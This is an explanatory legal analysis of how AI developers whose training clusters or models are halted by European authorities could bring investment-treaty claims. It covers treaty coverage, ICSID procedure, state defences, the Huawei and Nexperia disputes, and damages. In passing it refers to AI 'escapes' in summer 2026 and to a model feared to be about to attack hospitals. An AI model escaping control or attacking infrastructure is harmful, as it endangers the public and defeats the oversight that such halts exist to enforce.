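A foreign developer that recovers nothing in the national courts may still be able to claim compensation before an international tribunal, depending on its nationality. Under many investment treaties, two states promise to treat each other's companies fairly and let those companies bring claims directly against the host state. Usually three arbitrators decide the case. An investor that wins normally receives money years later rather than permission to restart. A single 90-day halt with a credible safety reason would probably not breach a treaty.

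### Which developers have a treaty

A US developer cannot bring a treaty claim over order B, the training halt in Germany. The 1954 friendship treaty between the United States and Germany protects property, but only the two governments can enforce it, before the International Court of Justice. The United States does have investment treaties with nine EU member states, all in central and eastern Europe. If the group's cluster were in Poland and a Polish authority issued the same order, the US parent could bring a claim.

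China has investment treaties with the United Kingdom and every EU member state except Ireland. The early treaties let investors arbitrate only the amount of compensation for an expropriation, while later ones, such as the 2003 treaty with Germany, cover most disputes.

| Developer's home | Cluster in Germany | Cluster in Poland | Cluster in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No claim | Claim possible | No claim |
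| China | Claim possible | Probably only about compensation for expropriation | Only about compensation for expropriation |
| France | EU law prevents it | EU law prevents it | No claim |

A Chinese developer whose treaty has a narrow arbitration clause might try to rely on a wider one in another of the host state's treaties. Many treaties promise investors treatment as good as the host state gives investors from any other country. Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different?* describes tribunals as "markedly divided" on whether this promise extends to arbitration. In June 2026 the Swedish Supreme Court held that one such promise did, relying mainly on its wording (*An arbitral tribunal has been deemed competent*, 2026). Tribunals elsewhere need not follow that ruling.

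No investor can use these treaties against order A, because the Commission issued it and the EU has no investment treaty with the United States. If Poland carried out a Commission decision, the group could sue Poland, but Poland would probably cite *Electrabel v. Hungary* (2012). In that case the tribunal held that Hungary was not responsible for terminating a power contract to the extent that a binding Commission decision required the termination.

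### Claims between EU states

A French developer cannot rely on an old investment treaty between France and Poland. In *Achmea* (2018), the Court of Justice held that the arbitration clause in the Dutch–Slovak treaty was contrary to EU law, because arbitrators might have to interpret EU law but could not refer questions to the Court. The tribunal in that case had ordered Slovakia to pay a Dutch insurer about €22 million for banning health insurers from distributing their profits. Twenty-three member states agreed in 2020 to end their investment treaties with each other. In *Komstroy* (2021), the Court extended its reasoning to the Energy Charter Treaty, a multilateral agreement that protects energy investments.

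Arbitrators have often kept jurisdiction over claims by investors from one EU country against another. In January 2026, one tribunal dismissed a Czech utility's €967 million claim against Bulgaria on the merits, according to Arnold & Porter (2026), the law firm that defended Bulgaria. But national courts in the EU can block these claims or refuse to enforce an award. The German energy company RWE dropped a €1.4 billion claim over the Dutch coal exit after Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against arbitration within the EU, according to LexisNexis' *RWE's €1.4bn ICSID ECT claim against the Netherlands discontinued* (2024).

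The restriction also affects American groups that own their European business through an EU company. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* concerns one example, an Energy Charter Treaty claim that ExxonMobil's Belgian subsidiary filed against the Netherlands in September 2024. An American AI developer that holds its Polish cluster through an Irish company should therefore bring the claim in the US parent's name, because the US–Poland treaty covers investments that a US company owns indirectly.

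### Moving the investment to a third country

A developer whose home country has no investment treaty with the host state can invest through a company in a country that does. Philip Morris, the American tobacco company, sued Uruguay through Swiss companies, as ICSID's *Decisions on Non-Disputing Party Participation* shows. Using a company from outside the EU also avoids the *Achmea* problem. Four investors from EU countries and one from Switzerland brought a joint claim against Poland. The Swedish Supreme Court's *In a case concerning the invalidity of an arbitral award* explains that the award was invalid for the EU investors but remained valid for the Swiss one.

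A developer that restructures to gain treaty protection has to do so before the dispute is foreseeable. Australia announced in April 2010 that it would require plain cigarette packets. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company in February 2011 and then sued under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. In 2015 the tribunal dismissed the case as an abuse of rights, because the dispute was already foreseeable when the company reorganised. An AI developer that moved its German cluster under a foreign holding company after the escapes of summer 2026 could face the same objection. Germany would have to show that this particular dispute was foreseeable by then, not just that regulators had become more worried about AI.

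Some treaties also let the host state deny protection to a company that has no real business in its supposed home country. A letterbox company may therefore give the group no protection, even if it was set up years earlier.

### From notice to enforcement

The investor must first show that it has an investment in the host country. Chips, long-term computing contracts and shares in a Polish subsidiary would normally qualify. A developer that only sells access to its model over the internet from California may have no investment in Poland, so a treaty claim is much better suited to challenging the halt of a local cluster than the withdrawal of a model from the market.

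The investor then notifies the government of the dispute and waits, typically for six months, while the two sides try to settle. If the group gave notice on 1 March 2027, the day the Polish order arrived, it could start arbitration in September, three months after the halt ended. Its treaty may also require it to choose between national courts and arbitration, as many older US treaties do. Tribunals have usually applied this rule only to the same company making the same claim, so the safer course is for the Polish subsidiary to challenge the order in the Polish courts while the US parent brings the treaty claim.

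Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank. States that have joined its convention must treat an ICSID award of money like a final judgment of their own courts. Australia's High Court held in 2023 that Spain had waived its immunity from the recognition and enforcement of such awards when it joined the convention, according to HFW's *International Arbitration Q4 2025* (2026).

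Poland has not joined the ICSID Convention, so an award against it would fall under the ordinary rules for international arbitration. These let courts at the place of arbitration set an award aside, and courts elsewhere refuse to enforce it, on limited grounds. Whether or not the Convention applies, the investor still has to find state property it can seize, and embassies and most other public assets are exempt.

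A start-up might want to sell its award to a specialist fund instead of pursuing a state for years. The English Court of Appeal made that harder in November 2026, when it held that the holder of an ICSID award against Spain could not assign its rights to a third party, according to WilmerHale's *Court of Appeal Rules that ICSID Awards Cannot be Assigned or Enforced* (2026). But a federal judge in Washington entered judgment for more than €106 million in favour of Blasket, which had taken over a Japanese investor's case against Spain (Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*).

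### What the investor must prove

A developer would probably allege indirect expropriation and a breach of fair and equitable treatment. Indirect expropriation requires "substantial deprivation", meaning that the investor remains the formal owner but loses most of the value or control of its investment. A 90-day halt would almost certainly fall short of this threshold, for much the same reasons that it would count as control of use rather than deprivation under the Convention's property right. An open-ended ban that left a specialised cluster without any profitable use could reach it.

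Fair and equitable treatment is the more promising claim because it does not require the loss of the whole investment. Tribunals ask whether the state acted arbitrarily, discriminated, denied a fair procedure or frustrated expectations on which the investor had reasonably relied. A written promise that a training run could go ahead would be strong evidence of such expectations. If there was no such promise, Poland could reply, as the Commission could under the Charter, that the AI Act came before the model.

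An order that breaks national law does not automatically breach the treaty. A developer might win in the Polish courts because the emergency statute did not cover AI training, but still lose the arbitration if officials had interpreted the statute in good faith. Tribunals are also reluctant to act as courts of appeal. In an award published in January 2026, one tribunal rejected a German investor's €90 million claim over its eviction from state-owned land in China and wrote that it was not a "municipal zoning" authority (Law360's *Tribunal Finds Jurisdiction, Rejects German Investor's 90M Euro Claim Against China* (2026)).

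### How the state would defend the halt

The state's best general defence is the police powers doctrine, under which a government owes no compensation for genuine, non-discriminatory and proportionate regulation that protects the public. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), Uruguay had required health warnings covering 80% of each cigarette packet and allowed only one version of each brand. Philip Morris stopped selling several products and claimed about $22 million. The tribunal found no expropriation, and a majority found no unfair treatment. The tribunal held that Uruguay could rely on the international evidence about smoking and did not have to prove the separate effect of each rule.

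An AI authority has less evidence than Uruguay, which had decades of research showing that tobacco is harmful. As in the courts, its defence would be strongest if it had repeatable tests of the halted model and weakest if it had let an equally dangerous rival continue.

Some treaties also have an essential security clause, and its wording can decide the case. In 2011 India cancelled a contract that gave the company Devas satellite capacity for mobile broadband, saying that it needed the frequencies for defence and other public purposes. Two groups of investors sued under different treaties:

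- The treaty with Mauritius covered measures "directed to" protecting essential security. The tribunal accepted this defence for the 60% of the spectrum that it attributed to military needs, but treated the taking of the remaining 40% as an expropriation. India owed about $111 million.
- The treaty with Germany covered measures only "to the extent necessary" for that protection. Deutsche Telekom's tribunal found that India had not shown that cancelling the contract was necessary, and awarded about $93 million.

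The US–Poland treaty also uses the word "necessary", so a tribunal would probably examine whether Poland needed to stop the run or could have isolated the cluster. If a government halted a run partly for safety and partly to free scarce electricity for local industry, a tribunal might follow the Mauritius case and order it to pay compensation for the second part.

If the treaty has no security clause, the state can plead necessity under general international law. It must show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and that it did not contribute substantially to that danger. Argentina pleaded both a treaty clause and necessity after its 2001 financial collapse. Several tribunals rejected the defence, but one, on nearly identical facts, excused Argentina from liability for a period of about 17 months. An AI authority would struggle to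 meet the "only way" condition whenever it was technically possible to isolate the system instead of halting development.

### Huawei's claim against Sweden

The closest case to a claim by a halted AI developer is Huawei's claim over its exclusion from Sweden's 5G networks. In October 2020 the Swedish telecoms regulator, citing national security, barred operators from using equipment in them from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier. Like an AI halt based on a forecast, the decision rested on what might happen. Huawei sent the government its *Written Notification of Dispute* (2020) on 31 December 2020 and filed its *Request for Arbitration* about a year later. It wants compensation under the China–Sweden treaty for all its losses.

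Huawei and Sweden disagree about whether Huawei has a protected investment. According to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023), Huawei owns its Swedish subsidiary through a Dutch company, and Sweden argues that the treaty does not protect Chinese investors' indirect holdings. Sweden also denies that Huawei had any right to supply 5G networks. Huawei replies that the treaty covers "every kind of asset" and that the ban stopped its subsidiary from performing existing contracts. It also complains about the removal of older 3G and 4G equipment and its exclusion from future 6G and 7G networks.

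Sweden asked the tribunal to decide these objections first, which might have ended the case early. The tribunal refused because the objections were intertwined with the merits (Law360, *ICSID Denies Sweden's Request To Bifurcate Huawei's 5G Ban Claim*, 2023). An AI developer could face the same objections if it held its cluster through a chain of companies, or if it brought a claim over a model it had no permission to release.

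The Commission then asked to support Sweden. In *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024), the tribunal let the Commission file 20 pages on the EU's 5G security policy, but not on the discretion that EU law gives member states over national security. The tribunal held that international law determines how much deference Sweden deserves. A state that halts an AI model could therefore use EU safety rules as evidence that it acted reasonably, but compliance with those rules would not settle the treaty claim.

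The tribunal heard the case in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024, and the last filings were due in June 2025 (ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024)). In August 2026 the investment database of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, still listed the case as pending, with a claim of 5.2 billion Swedish kronor, somewhat under €500 million. As of 6 December 2026, almost six years after Huawei's notice, no award was publicly known. If the group's case against Poland took as long to reach a hearing as Huawei's did, it would be heard in early 2031.

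Earlier awards on security measures suggest that Huawei will find it hard to win. The network operators may do better in domestic courts. For example, in June 2026 a Danish court ordered the state to pay one of them US$12 million for removing Huawei equipment (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*).

### Wingtech and Nexperia

A Dutch dispute resembles order B in another way, because the government used an old emergency law for a new technological risk. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister invoked a 1952 law on the availability of goods against Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The order let him block or reverse company decisions, such as a decision to move production to China. The government said it wanted to prevent a future shortage, not to end an existing one.

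Sterling (2026) reports in *Wingtech pursues international arbitration against Dutch state over Nexperia seizure* that Wingtech gave notice under the Dutch–Chinese treaty on 15 October and sought up to $8 billion. The six-month waiting period ended in April 2026. Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reported that Wingtech was still preparing its case in May. As of 6 December 2026, no formal request for arbitration was publicly known.

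Wingtech's claim looks difficult. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?* doubts that the company could prove expropriation, because the minister had not used his new powers to block any decision. It considers a claim of unfair treatment more plausible, since the government arguably stretched a law about war and related emergencies. But the law was already in force when Wingtech invested, and a tribunal might require "blatant disregard" of it before finding a breach. The treaty has no security clause, so the Netherlands would have to plead necessity.

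Proving causation is a further problem. Within days of the order, an Amsterdam court suspended Wingtech's controlling shareholder as a director of Nexperia and placed nearly all the voting rights under independent administration. The Dutch government can argue that the court, rather than the order, caused the loss of control. A halted AI developer would have the same difficulty if a cloud provider cancelled its contract, or a court froze its equipment, around the time of the halt.

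Neither case will soon show how tribunals treat short emergency closures, and pandemic claims have not yet shown this either. Lawyers predicted many treaty claims over lockdowns, but no widely known award has decided whether a state had to compensate a foreign investor for an ordinary business closure. In one prominent claim, French operators of Santiago's airport sued Chile in 2021 over its refusal to revise their concession after air traffic collapsed, not over an order to close.

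### Why tribunals award money

A tribunal can in principle order a state to restore the earlier situation, but it rarely does. Arbitrators hesitate to tell a government to repeal a safety measure, and the ICSID Convention obliges other states to enforce only the financial part of an award. Some treaties let the state pay damages instead of restoring property. Tribunals can also recommend or order temporary measures, but they will seldom use them to suspend the halt if money can repair the investor's loss.

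Compensation should put the investor in the position it would have been in without the breach. For an established business, tribunals often estimate future cash flows and discount them, since money expected later is worth less today and may never arrive. For a young business, they may award only what the investor spent. But in *Tethyan Copper v. Pakistan* (2019), a mining company that had spent about $220 million on a mine it never built won more than $4 billion before interest, because the arbitrators accepted a forecast of the mine's profits.

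A fast-growing AI company would cite that award, and the result would depend heavily on the assumptions. Suppose the company had spent €200 million on a model when Poland permanently banned it. The company had expected the model to earn profits of €100 million in the first year, €200 million in the second and €300 million in the third, before a better model replaced it.

| Assumption | Discount rate of 10% | Discount rate of 30% |
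|---|---|---|
| The model sells for three years | €482 million | €332 million |
| A rival makes it obsolete after two | €256 million | €195 million |

The least favourable assumptions produce a valuation slightly below what the group had already spent. A copper mine can produce for decades and sells a product with a public price, but nobody can confidently predict when an AI model will become obsolete. This is a good reason for arbitrators to base compensation on the group's costs, or at least to use a high discount rate.

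The loss from a 90-day halt is much smaller. If all three years of profits arrived three months late, the delay would cost the group about €11 million at a 10% discount rate, in addition to the €90 million for the idle cluster. The treaty protects only the investment in Poland, so the group would have to show that the lost profits belonged to its Polish business and not to its worldwide sales.

A company's purchase price or latest funding round is another starting point for estimating losses, but neither proves how much was later lost. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) puts Nexperia's purchase price at about $4.5 billion. Wingtech's claim is nearly twice that and about 24 times Nexperia's 2024 profit of $331 million.

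### Do the claims deter governments?

Critics of investment treaties argue that the threat of a large award discourages governments from protecting the public. New Zealand's tobacco regulation provides some evidence. In 2013 the government said it would wait for the legal challenges to Australia's plain packaging to be resolved before bringing its own rules into force, and it passed its law only in 2016, after Philip Morris had lost. A government considering a long ban on large training runs might similarly wait for another country to be sued first.

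Defenders of the treaties can point to governments that kept policies that investors challenged. Australia and Uruguay retained their tobacco rules, the Netherlands retained its coal exit despite RWE's claim, and Sweden has maintained its exclusion of Huawei throughout the arbitration.

Trade pressure explains the Dutch minister's suspension of the Nexperia order better than the threat of arbitration does, although the suspension came five weeks after Wingtech's notice. Before the suspension, China had blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, which European carmakers needed. Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) notes that the suspension followed talks between China, the United States and the Netherlands, and that the minister did not revoke the order.

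It is hard to measure how much the threat of treaty claims deters governments, since they seldom announce that they abandoned a measure for fear of a lawsuit. The threat is unlikely to matter much for a short emergency halt. Most American developers could not bring a treaty claim against most European governments, the likely award is modest, and ministers who believe that a model is about to attack hospitals will worry more about the attack than about a claim. The threat could matter more for an open-ended ban, because a state would have years to consider the possible cost and a foreign developer could claim the value of its whole local business.
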